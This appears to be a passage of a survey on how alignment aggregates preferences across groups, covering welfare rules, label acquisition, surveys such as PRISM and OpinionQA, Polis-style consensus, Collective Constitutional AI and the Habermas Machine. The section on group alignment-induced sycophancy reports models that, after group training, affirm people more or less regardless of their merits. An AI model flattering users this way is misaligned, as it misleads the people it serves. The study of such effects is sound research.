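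Here every gain for the worst-served country lowers the average. If training works perfectly, no rule can have a higher average than the averaging rule, because that rule maximises the average. Yet in the ranking results above, APPA had a higher average than the averaging rule in five of six cases. Its advantage there must come from something other than how it trades off groups. APPA may be easier to optimise or carry over better to new questions, or the result may be due to chance. The higher average could still be a good practical reason to use APPA, but it isn't evidence that APPA balances groups more fairly.

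Surveys suit this kind of test because a researcher can score one output against the known opinions of every group, which is rarely possible with open-ended answers. In these experiments, however, PluralLLM's predictions serve as the target in both training and testing. If PluralLLM misjudges a country's opinions, the model learns the error and scores higher for reproducing it.

The task also makes compromise easier than it often is in conversation. A set of probabilities can represent several opinions at once, whereas a model that drafts a law or advises a patient usually has to commit to one answer. When Gemma assigned probabilities for countries, APPA's average score was 0.861 and its worst was 0.843, which leaves little room for the rules to produce different results. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may make it relatively easy to satisfy all groups, and propose tests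 with more conflicting preferences and open-ended tasks. The task also measures how well a model predicts what people think, which is different from giving them an answer they find useful.

The largest model had three billion parameters. Small models make it practical to repeat an experiment under many rules, and they can reveal a rule's faults, such as when averaging leaves a group worse off than before training. But on one task, the rules ranked differently for the smallest model than for the other two, so the ranking may change again with much larger models.

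None of these runs included a guaranteed floor, the rule that most student groups chose behind the veil. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) includes one in a comparison based on 2,387 annotators. Some annotators were harmed under the utilitarian rule, standard RLHF and a form of random dictatorship. With a floor, nobody's welfare fell below the chosen level, but average welfare was lower, and it fell further as the floor rose.

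### Choosing whose labels to collect

A developer can also apply a welfare rule before training, when deciding whom to ask. Human labels are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to predict which answer a person would prefer. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), which spends a limited budget of human labels where they add most to a welfare function.

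The people in their study are personas, meaning user profiles with recorded preferences. Persona $i$'s utility $U_i$ is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent it. A human label has no error, so each one raises the utility of the persona it comes from. The objective is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + 0.5)^\rho}{\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,\ \rho \neq 0,$$

with a logarithm in place of the power at $\rho = 0$. This is Atkinson's family again, with a constant of 0.5 added to each utility. The weights $w_i$ let the developer favour a target group, such as students for an educational assistant. At $\rho = 1$ and equal weights, the rule maximises average label quality. If exactly one allocation maximises the lowest utility, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects it whatever the weights.

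WAPA has to estimate the errors before human labels are available, so it compares the base model's predictions with the average prediction of three other models. Suppose the base model gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred. If the other models' average is also 70%, the expected squared error is 0.21. If their average is 40%, the expected error is 0.33, and a human label there is worth more. WAPA repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain in welfare. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best set of comparisons for the estimated objective, because each label affects only one persona and further labels for that persona never become more valuable.

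WAPA was tested on collections of personas with synthetic preferences, with the recorded labels revealed for 20% of comparisons. The target group was a random 10% of personas. In the priority setting, its members had double weight and $\rho$ was −5. These are the label utilities for the African collection, in per cent.

| How the developer chose the labels | All personas | Worst-served 10% | Target group |
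|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, highest average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, priority setting | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Even when it maximised the average, WAPA served the worst-off tenth five to six points better than random selection across the four main collections. With equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 added only 0.08 to 0.29 points. Finding the labels that the model gets wrong therefore helped the worst-off far more than giving them priority, partly because the priority was mild. At $\rho = -5$, a persona with a utility of 0.77 counts only about 26% more than one with 0.82, whereas every member of the target group counts double.

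The two kinds of priority also draw on the same budget, so strengthening one leaves less for the other. In the priority setting, the target group gained about four points over the average-maximising version, but the worst-off tenth lost slightly in three of the four collections. When the target group had double weight and low utility had no extra priority, the group gained nine to ten points and received more than a third of all labels.

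Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the mixed labels with DPO. In the priority setting, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought over AI labels alone, compared with 50–59% for the strongest competing method. The choice of priorities made little difference after training. On the two collections where they varied the priorities, each measure differed by at most 0.13 points across four settings for the personas in the training data, while WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points.

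As in Group Robust Preference Optimization, the policy can answer each persona differently, so better labels for one don't require worse answers for another. In a small test, 13 people ranked the policies' answers by how well they suited a persona. WAPA and the policy trained on all the true labels had about the same average rank (2.30 against 2.31), although the fully labelled policy ranked first more often (38% against 27%). None of the raters judged answers to their own questions.

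## How real groups disagree and who defines them

The aggregation rules give different results only when groups want different things. In the survey experiments, the rules' scores were often close, possibly because the countries' opinions overlapped. How much real groups disagree depends on what people are asked, which answers they can choose from, and how a researcher sorts them into groups.

### What people disagree about

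*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Before the conversations, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much various qualities of a model mattered to them. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values. Those ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and nearly followed a bell curve.

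A more factual model would therefore please almost everyone, and no aggregation rule would reject it. The rules matter where one group prefers an answer that another dislikes. But these ratings describe preferences in the abstract, and they correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers. The conversations also overstate everyday conflict, because Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have six, including two about their values and two about something controversial.

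PRISM participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so the dataset records how strongly they felt. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are. If one person rates two answers 100 and 0 and another rates them 45 and 55, an average favours the first person's choice, although the second may feel just as strongly but avoid the ends of the slider.

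PRISM links each rating to the rater's profile, so researchers can study how the choice of raters affects different populations. One of the dataset's three case studies does this. In the four-policy example, suppose group 1 supplies 60% of the raters but only 30% of the users. A developer who maximises the raters' average selects A, which gives the users 4.4 on average and group 2 only 2, although C would have given everyone 5. Maximin selects C whatever the proportions, as long as both groups are in the sample.

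*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of them written to express different values. Most prompts concerned two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

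In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced response, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Country is therefore a weak predictor of which answer a person will prefer. Some of the spread must be noise. With about seven prompts per scale, people choosing at random among the three written responses would also cluster around the middle, and about a third of them would land more than 0.15 from it on a scale from 0 to 1.

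The models varied much less than people did. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models the same prompts, and in English nearly all the responses were secular-rational and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales.

This uniformity can hide conflict between groups, because the responses that people compare usually come from such models. When four responses were sampled per prompt, they included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Suppose a religious user and a secular user both ask for comfort after a loss, and each sees the same four secular answers. They may well choose the same one. A reward model fitted to their choices would then show no disagreement between them, and the developer would never discover an answer that serves the religious user better.

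Sampling responses from more models hardly helped. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, but standard training methods still could not learn these preferences from them. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the two rates to 60% and 53% and made the preferences much easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

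### Variation between and within groups

Two groups can have opposite majorities even though most of the disagreement lies inside each of them. Suppose shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of two equally large groups agree with a statement, and $\bar p$ is the average of the two. The total variation in answers then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\tfrac12\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\tfrac14(p_1-p_2)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

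| Agreement in the two groups | Variation between groups | Variation within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 99% |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 96% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 84% |
| 80% and 20% | 36% | 64% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 36% |

A developer who applies maximin to group averages addresses only the disagreement between groups, shown in the middle column. If two groups split 60–40 and 40–60, a perfectly fair settlement between them leaves almost all the disagreement unresolved, because most of it is within each group.

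In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set aside 1,065 questions for training from OpinionQA, the set of American survey questions used in the previous section. They counted how many of these questions had groups that did not all share the same most common answer.

| Groups compared | Questions with different most common answers |
|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 939 (88%) |
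| Three education levels | 758 (71%) |
| Three income levels | 648 (61%) |
| Three marital statuses | 645 (61%) |
| Men and women | 450 (42%) |

Party divides Americans far more often than gender does, at least among those who lean towards a party. Zhao and colleagues left out everyone else. But counting how often groups' most common answers differ exaggerates the distance between the groups. If 52% of men and 48% of women agree with a statement, their most common answers differ, even though gender accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in answers.

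The formula can separate variation between countries from variation within them using only the national answer shares in GlobalOpinionQA, but those shares cannot show which people within a country disagree. OpinionQA can show this because it links each respondent's answers to their demographic details. In the federated experiments on similar survey data, a single set of probabilities came close to every country's predicted opinions, which suggests that most of the variation in those predictions also lay within countries. For answers written by a model, Community Alignment is better suited to the calculation because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. The calculation counts careless choices as variation within groups, so a researcher would also need repeated or related questions to separate them from real disagreement.

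### A gain for every group and a wider gap

Zhao and colleagues used the OpinionQA answers to train a separate version of a model for each of 13 groups. They rewrote the questions as messages to a chatbot and generated replies that argued for each option. In every training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the other reply argued for a different one. Groups compared with one another, such as Democrats and Republicans, received equal numbers of pairs on the same questions. They scored each version by the share of about 265 new questions on which it favoured its group's most common answer.

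With DPO, every group's score rose on each of the four models tested. Averaged over the models, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups also widened in every comparison.

| Groups compared | Lowest score before | Lowest score after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 34.9% | 41.7% | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| Gender | 39.0% | 43.6% | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Education | 39.1% | 45.5% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
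| Income | 39.8% | 46.2% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Marital status | 40.0% | 44.9% | 0.4 | 4.2 |

The unequal gains by party, gender and marital status are larger than the choice of test questions would explain, but that choice may explain the unequal gains by education and income. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much the gaps would vary between runs.

The training was an improvement under the Pareto criterion, and also under maximin, because the lowest score rose in every comparison. An egalitarian can still object that Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained almost twice as much. Holding Democrats back would lower their score without helping Republicans, so the stronger objection is to how the training effort was divided. If some of the work on the Democratic version could have raised the Republican score further, a developer who follows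 maximin should have shifted that work to the Republican version. Zhao and colleagues caution that unequal gains are not unfair in themselves, since one group's answers may be further from the original model's or less consistent with one another.

The improvement also holds only for groups as a whole, not necessarily for all their members. If 60% of a group prefers one answer and 40% prefers another, training that moves the model from the second answer to the first raises the group's score but leaves 40% of its members worse off. The improvement depended on the training method too. When the researchers trained one of the models only to imitate the preferred replies, its score for men fell from 44.2% to 40.4%.

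Opinion scores do not measure other changes in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues gave the models 200 posts on non-political questions, written by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Versions trained for Republicans affirmed the writers less than the original models did, and in three of the four models the version trained for Democrats affirmed them more. A group might welcome or resent such a change, so a developer who claims a Pareto improvement would have to ask about these effects too.

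### Welfare under a limit on harm

A developer can treat every person as a party instead of averaging over groups. Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues take this approach in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as brevity or warmth. They reduce everything that matters about a model to one list of numbers, its impact vector, which gives how much more of each feature the model delivers than it would if it chose between answers by tossing a coin.

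Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the two answers to question $z$, and $s_z$ the probability that the model picks the first. If $\theta_n$ lists how much person $n$ values each feature, the impact vector and the person's welfare are

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(s_z - \tfrac12)\big], \qquad U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi.$$

Two models with the same impact vector give everyone the same welfare, even if their parameters differ. Any mixture of two achievable impact vectors is also achievable, at least in the limit, and welfare is a weighted sum. Finding the best model under a limit on harm is therefore a linear optimisation problem.

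Suppose half the questions offer a choice between a brief answer and a long one, and the other half between a warm answer and a neutral one. The two answers to each question differ by 2 in the relevant feature. The brevity entry of the impact vector is then the model's probability of choosing the brief answer minus one half, and the warmth entry is its probability of choosing the warm answer minus one half. Ana's weights on brevity and warmth are 4 and 1, and Ben's are −2 and 1.

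| Rule | Brief answers | Warm answers | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 100% | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Highest average, nobody below 0 | 75% | 100% | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Maximin | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximising average welfare leaves Ben worse off than coin tosses would. A floor of zero prevents this but lowers Ana's welfare. The solution still maximises a weighted average, but Ben now has twice Ana's weight. In general, only people whose floor is binding receive extra weight. Each further rise in the floor reduces average welfare by at least as much as the last rise of the same size.

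Maximin is the special case in which the developer sets the floor as high as it can guarantee to everyone at once and breaks ties by choosing the highest average. The guaranteed floor that students chose behind the veil therefore lies on a scale from the utilitarian rule to maximin.

A floor of zero on this scale does not require comparing Ben's utility with Ana's, because doubling all of Ben's weights doubles his welfare without changing whether it is above zero. The same is true of a floor that limits each person's loss to, say, 5% of the most they could gain. A common floor of 0.5, like maximin, does depend on how the developer scales Ben's utility relative to Ana's. Maximising average welfare subject to any of these floors still requires gains to be comparable between people.

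### Results from kidneys to trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to people's choices in four areas: which patient should receive a kidney, where donated food should go, which response from a language model is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident (the trolley problem). The language-model data came from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, and the food data from only 19 people connected with a food charity.

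Random dictatorship, one of the rules tested, decides each question as a randomly drawn person would. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, but average welfare is lower than it could be.

| Choices about | Average majority | Average welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 83% | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 80% | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 76% | 31.0% |
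| Trolley problems | about 70% | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where majorities are narrower. In theory it has no upper limit, because random dictatorship, like majority voting, ignores how much people care. The worst cases resemble the Pell Grant example, where a few people have far more at stake than the majority. None of the four datasets had that structure. People mostly agreed on which features of a patient or a food recipient should count in their favour, but disagreed about how much. On trolley problems and language-model responses, they often also disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against.

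The rules without a floor left some Community Alignment annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. The gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widened as people's choices were assumed to be more decisive. With decisive choices, random dictatorship produced the least variation in welfare across people in all four areas. A developer who accepts its 26% loss in average welfare therefore gets more equal results as well as honest reports.

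Most of the loss from imposing a floor came from a small number of annotators whose floor was binding, and everyone else would have done noticeably better without them. These annotators are also hard to identify. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each annotator's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate everyone's effect on everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39, compared with 0.90 for kidneys, where each person had made hundreds of comparisons. The floors protect people's estimated preferences, so a developer with 50 or 60 comparisons per person may protect the wrong people.

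### How boundaries change the choice

Whoever defines the groups can change the outcome without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose the two groups in the four-policy example are equally large, and a tenth of group 1, or 5% of all users, disagrees with the rest. The table splits group 1 into these dissenters and the other members, whose utilities together average to the group's original values.

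| Policy | Group 1, other members | Group 1, dissenters | Group 2 | Minimum, two groups | Minimum, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 8.5 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Maximin selects C with two groups and B with three. Splitting group 1 lets 5% of users change the policy, because maximin ignores group size. Whether this is fair depends on the dissenters. They get almost nothing under C, and group 1's average didn't show this. But a developer who already wanted B could also have looked for a subgroup that would justify it.

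If each group is weighted by its size, the utilitarian rule still selects A, because the split leaves the overall average unchanged. If every group counts equally, the sums become 14, 18, 11 and 16, and B wins. The utilitarian rule therefore also depends on the boundaries when groups of different sizes get equal weights.

Splitting also brings D back onto the Pareto front, because the dissenters prefer it to B, which dominated it before. If a group's utility is the average over its members, splitting groups can add policies to the front but never remove them. A policy that is at least as good as another for every subgroup and better for some is also at least as good for every larger group and better for some. Any policy that was undominated with the larger groups therefore remains undominated after a split. The lowest group utility can only fall or stay the same, since at least one subgroup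 is always at or below its group's average.

Floors depend on group boundaries in the same way. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a developer can set floors for groups instead of individuals. If Ana and Ben form one group, the policy with the highest average gives their group 1.0, which meets a floor of zero even though Ben remains at −0.5. A developer can guard against boundaries chosen to favor a particular policy by fixing the groups before comparing policies and reporting the results under several ways of dividing users.

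### Demographic groups, clusters and individuals

Defining groups by demographics lets outsiders check how a model serves each group. A developer can also recruit more people from a group that has supplied little data, and knows something about a new user's group before that user has rated anything. But demographic labels often predict preferences poorly. If half of every age group wants blunt answers and half wants tact, every age group has the same average preference, so applying maximin across age groups does not reveal the conflict.

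Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic attributes suitable for defining and auditing a population, but not for assuming that a group has one typical viewpoint. The categories also depend on choices made by survey designers and researchers. The survey behind OpinionQA offered only two gender options. Zhao and colleagues counted independents with the party they leaned towards, and combined divorced, separated and widowed people to have enough respondents.

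Learned clusters, such as those found by expectation-maximisation, group people by how their preferences differ, so they would separate people who prefer blunt responses from those who prefer tactful ones. However, dividing people by their answers produces groups with different averages even if everyone answered at random. To check for this, a developer can test whether the clusters predict comparisons not used to form them. The clusters also depend on which responses people saw. If no response expressed traditional values, no cluster can form around them. Learned clusters also make it harder to hold anyone to account, because nobody outside the company can say who belongs to a given cluster or speak for it.

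Treating every individual as a party avoids drawing group boundaries but requires the most data. For Community Alignment annotators, who made 57 comparisons each on average, Wojtowicz and colleagues' model predicted new choices correctly 74.5% of the time. With thousands of parties, almost every policy is on the Pareto front, and the maximin choice may depend on the one person whose preferences the model has estimated least accurately. A limit on harm is easier to apply at this level than maximin because it gives extra weight only to people below the floor it sets.

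These approaches can check one another. A developer might learn clusters for training, then measure the result for each demographic group and for the worst-served individuals. If a policy serves every age group equally but serves one cluster badly, age was the wrong way to define the groups for that decision.

### Overlapping groups and missing people

Everyone belongs to several demographic groups at once, and serving each group well on average can still leave many people badly served. Suppose users divide into four equal sets.

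| Policy | Older women | Older men | Younger women | Younger men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Q | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Under P, women, men, older users and younger users each average 5, so maximin over those four groups selects P. But half of all users get only 2 under P, and maximin over the combinations of age and gender selects Q.

Crossing the five attributes that Zhao and colleagues used gives 108 groups. If the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators were spread evenly across them, each group would have about 22 people, and Zhao and colleagues required more than 30 respondents before trusting a group's most common answer. A developer therefore has to choose the combinations of attributes that matter for a particular use, or share information between groups and accept that the smallest ones will look more like the others than they are.

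Wu and Bodhwani point out that overlapping groups, unlike separate ones, cannot simply be combined into a population average. If a developer adds up the utilities of all listed groups, someone who reported five attributes is counted five times, while someone who reported one is counted once. Weighting individual people and then adding up their utilities avoids this double counting.

None of these calculations include people who gave no feedback. PRISM contains only English speakers, and its participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated. Community Alignment covers five countries, and OpinionQA covers one. Zhao and colleagues' experiment has no version of the model for people who would not name a party or a leaning. Maximin protects the worst-off group in the data, which may not be the worst-off group among users, and a Pareto improvement for everyone in the sample may harm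 someone outside it.

In the example of Ana and Ben, if only Ana gives feedback, a floor of zero protects only her, and the developer selects the policy that leaves Ben at −0.5. If Ben also gave feedback, the same floor would leave Ana 1.0 worse off, so users already in the sample may have little interest in adding others.

Weighting can correct for groups that are underrepresented in the data, but not for groups that are missing from it. If a group makes up 5% of users and 1% of 3,000 raters, counting each of its 30 raters five times restores its share, although the estimate still relies on only 30 people. If a group has no raters, the developer has to recruit some, as Kirk and colleagues did by setting quotas for 33 countries outside the United States and Britain, or find other evidence of how the model serves people who never rate its answers. Some of these people, such as patients waiting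 for a kidney, are not users at all.

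## Public-input systems that aggregate across groups

Several organisations have asked the public for its views, and each used a rule to combine the answers of people who disagree, though few describe that rule in terms of welfare. Opinion platforms multiply the groups' rates of agreement or take the lowest rate. An AI mediator runs a simulated election, and the social network X tries to separate a note's quality from its appeal to one political side. OpenAI surveys the public and leaves the decision to internal review.

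### Multiplying rates of agreement

Polis is an online platform where people discuss a policy question by submitting short statements and voting "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. It informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing. The software maps each participant's votes to a point on a plane, so that people who vote alike lie close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the points into opinion groups. Polis then ranks statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the groups' rates of agreement:

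$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* estimates each rate by adding 1 to a group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes, then dividing the first sum by the second. A group that has not voted counts as 50%, and three agree votes out of three count as 80%, so a handful of votes has less effect.

The formula is Nash welfare with agreement rates as utilities. Unlike reward scores, these rates have a natural zero, because 0% means the same in every group. But they don't measure how strongly anyone feels. The table compares two statements for groups of equal size.

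| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 65% | 0.36 | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |

The first statement has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. Their products are equal, because switching from the second to the first multiplies group 1's rate by 1.5 and divides group 2's by 1.5. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, ranks statements by the minimum. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this approach max-min agreement.

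Multiplying the groups' agreement rates comes close to giving each group a veto, as The Computational Democracy Project intends. If none of the 18 voters in a small group agree with a statement, the group's estimated agreement rate is 1/20, so the statement cannot score above 0.05 however popular it is in other groups.

The product also ignores group size, so among statements with the same number of supporters, it can favour one that most of the larger group does not support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) considers groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 people support. The minimum is highest when 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one agree, which is 60% of each. The product is highest when 30 people in each group agree, which is everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large one. The product is then 0.43, compared with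 0.36 when 60% of each group agrees.

Blair and colleagues mainly criticise both platforms for relying on a single division into groups, which may miss other conflicts. To score a statement, they propose taking each of the other statements in turn and dividing people into those who agree with it and those who don't. The score is the average over all these divisions. In their tests, the resulting rankings were much more stable than Polis's when many votes were missing. The method reduces the influence of whoever draws the group boundaries, but not of whoever chooses the statements people vote on.

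### A constitution from public votes

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Polis to decide how a language model should behave. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle from a written list, called a constitution. These judgements replace people's comparisons in the part of training that discourages harmful answers.

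The participants were 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had struggled with the task. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, leaving 275. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution cannot give a model that ability.

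Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers added statements in descending order of group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, matching the number in Anthropic's own constitution to keep the two comparable. This produced a cut-off of 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches this score if about 85% of each group agrees. The cut-off therefore also set a minimum of 72.3% agreement in each group, because a statement below that in one group would miss the cut-off even if the other group were unanimous.

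The choice between the product, the minimum and the average probably mattered little here, because the public mostly agreed. The median statement scored 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% agreement in each group. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

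Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The last two rows below are Elo scores, which express how often raters preferred one model to another.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
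| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The difference in harmlessness is barely statistically significant. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. On questions from American opinion surveys, its answers matched every political group's views two to three points less closely than the other model's did. By that measure, Anthropic's constitution Pareto-dominates the public one. But the public model more often declined to give an opinion, which is consistent with the impartiality participants asked for.

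None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows a given principle. The vote shows what participants agreed to, but there is only indirect evidence that their principles affected the model's behaviour.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The larger of the two opinion groups could not pass a statement alone, so the objection is too strong as a description of how the groups were combined, but it is right about minorities within them. Suppose 10% of participants reject a statement that everyone else supports. If the clustering spreads them evenly over both groups, the score is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and the statement passes. If they form a third group, the score is close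 to zero. Whether the rule protects them depends on whether they also vote alike on other statements, because Polis groups participants by their overall voting patterns.

### Ranking drafts by predicted agreement

Voting on short statements limits people to what someone has already written. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write new statements for particular groups. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, mostly in groups of four or five, and asked them questions such as whether to lower the speed limit.

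1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. A version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, reads the opinions and drafts 16 consensus statements.
3. A reward model predicts from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each draft.
4. A welfare function from Atkinson's family combines the predictions, and the group sees the draft with the highest result.
5. Everyone rates the statement on a seven-point scale.

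The developer can set the welfare function anywhere from the average to the minimum, and Bakker and colleagues used the average in their main tests. Groups preferred the resulting statements to those from the same base model without further training more than 70% of the time. In 65% of cases, people preferred their favourite generated statement to their favourite opinion from another member. About half the questions divided the group that discussed them, and in 40.8% of these cases the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

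The statements depended on who had contributed. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less than the others did, although both groups rated its quality about equally.

A separate test compared the welfare functions and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating. One possible reason is that the functions only ranked 16 finished drafts, all from a model that had already read every opinion and tried to reconcile them. Selecting by the average had also already raised the lowest rating compared with the simpler models.

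The reward model may also have misidentified who was worst off. Bakker and colleagues trained it on which of two statements the same person rated higher, so its scores have no fixed zero point, as with the group reward models discussed earlier. This can change which statement has the highest minimum score, but not which has the highest average. They assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system's successor, calls this assumption questionable and adds that people could gain influence by exaggerating their views. The null result therefore doesn't show that using the average or the minimum would give the same results if a developer could measure people's agreement on a common scale.

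### The Habermas Machine

The successor is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 5,734 people in the UK used it. Like its predecessor, it drafts statements and predicts each member's reaction, but it converts the predictions into rankings and holds a simulated election. Members then write critiques of the winning statement, and the system drafts revised versions and selects one.

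Rankings remove the need to compare how strongly different people feel. The essay gives the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule. The method compares drafts two at a time by how many members prefer each, and any draft that beats all the others wins. Adding near-copies of a draft does not split its votes under this method, though it can change the result of a Borda count.

This rule alone does little for a minority. If three of five members have the same favourite draft, it wins, however much the other two dislike it. Any protection has to come from the drafts and the critiques. To measure it, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numerical representations and placed them on a line from agreement to disagreement with the proposal. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36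 after the critiques. The measure is rough, since positions on the line explained only 41% of the variation in people's own ratings. But the increase makes sense, because people who dislike the first statement have the most to criticise.

Members also preferred the statements revised in response to critiques, choosing them over the earlier versions 64–68% of the time in three large samples. When the researchers gave some groups revisions that ignored the critiques, members ranked those lower, so they were not merely favoring the latest version.

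In another test, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with training and a promised bonus for winning. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better or worse at including the minority's. The mediators were not professionals and received no critiques, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an experienced mediator would have done.

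Discussion through the machine also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question, which is 60 points for a group split four to one. The gap grew by about eight points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The larger side gained supporters in 29–32% of discussions, compared with 20–26% for the smaller side. A statement can therefore give a minority's views more than proportional weight even as the minority shrinks. The ratings do not distinguish people who changed their minds for good reasons, and so lost nothing, from people who gave way to social pressure and may have lost something.

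The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They found some evidence of a common shift on five of nine questions, including asylum policy and prison numbers, and no change on Brexit.

### Support from both sides in Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X add context to posts that may mislead. Contributors rate each note, and X shows it publicly only if it wins support across political divisions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the model behind this decision. It predicts contributor $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

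$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general baseline, $i_u$ is how generously the contributor rates, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The last term is large when the contributor and the note have similar viewpoints. The algorithm learns the viewpoints $f_u$ and $f_n$ from the ratings, without a list of political positions. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives $i_n \ge 0.40$ as the threshold for showing a note.

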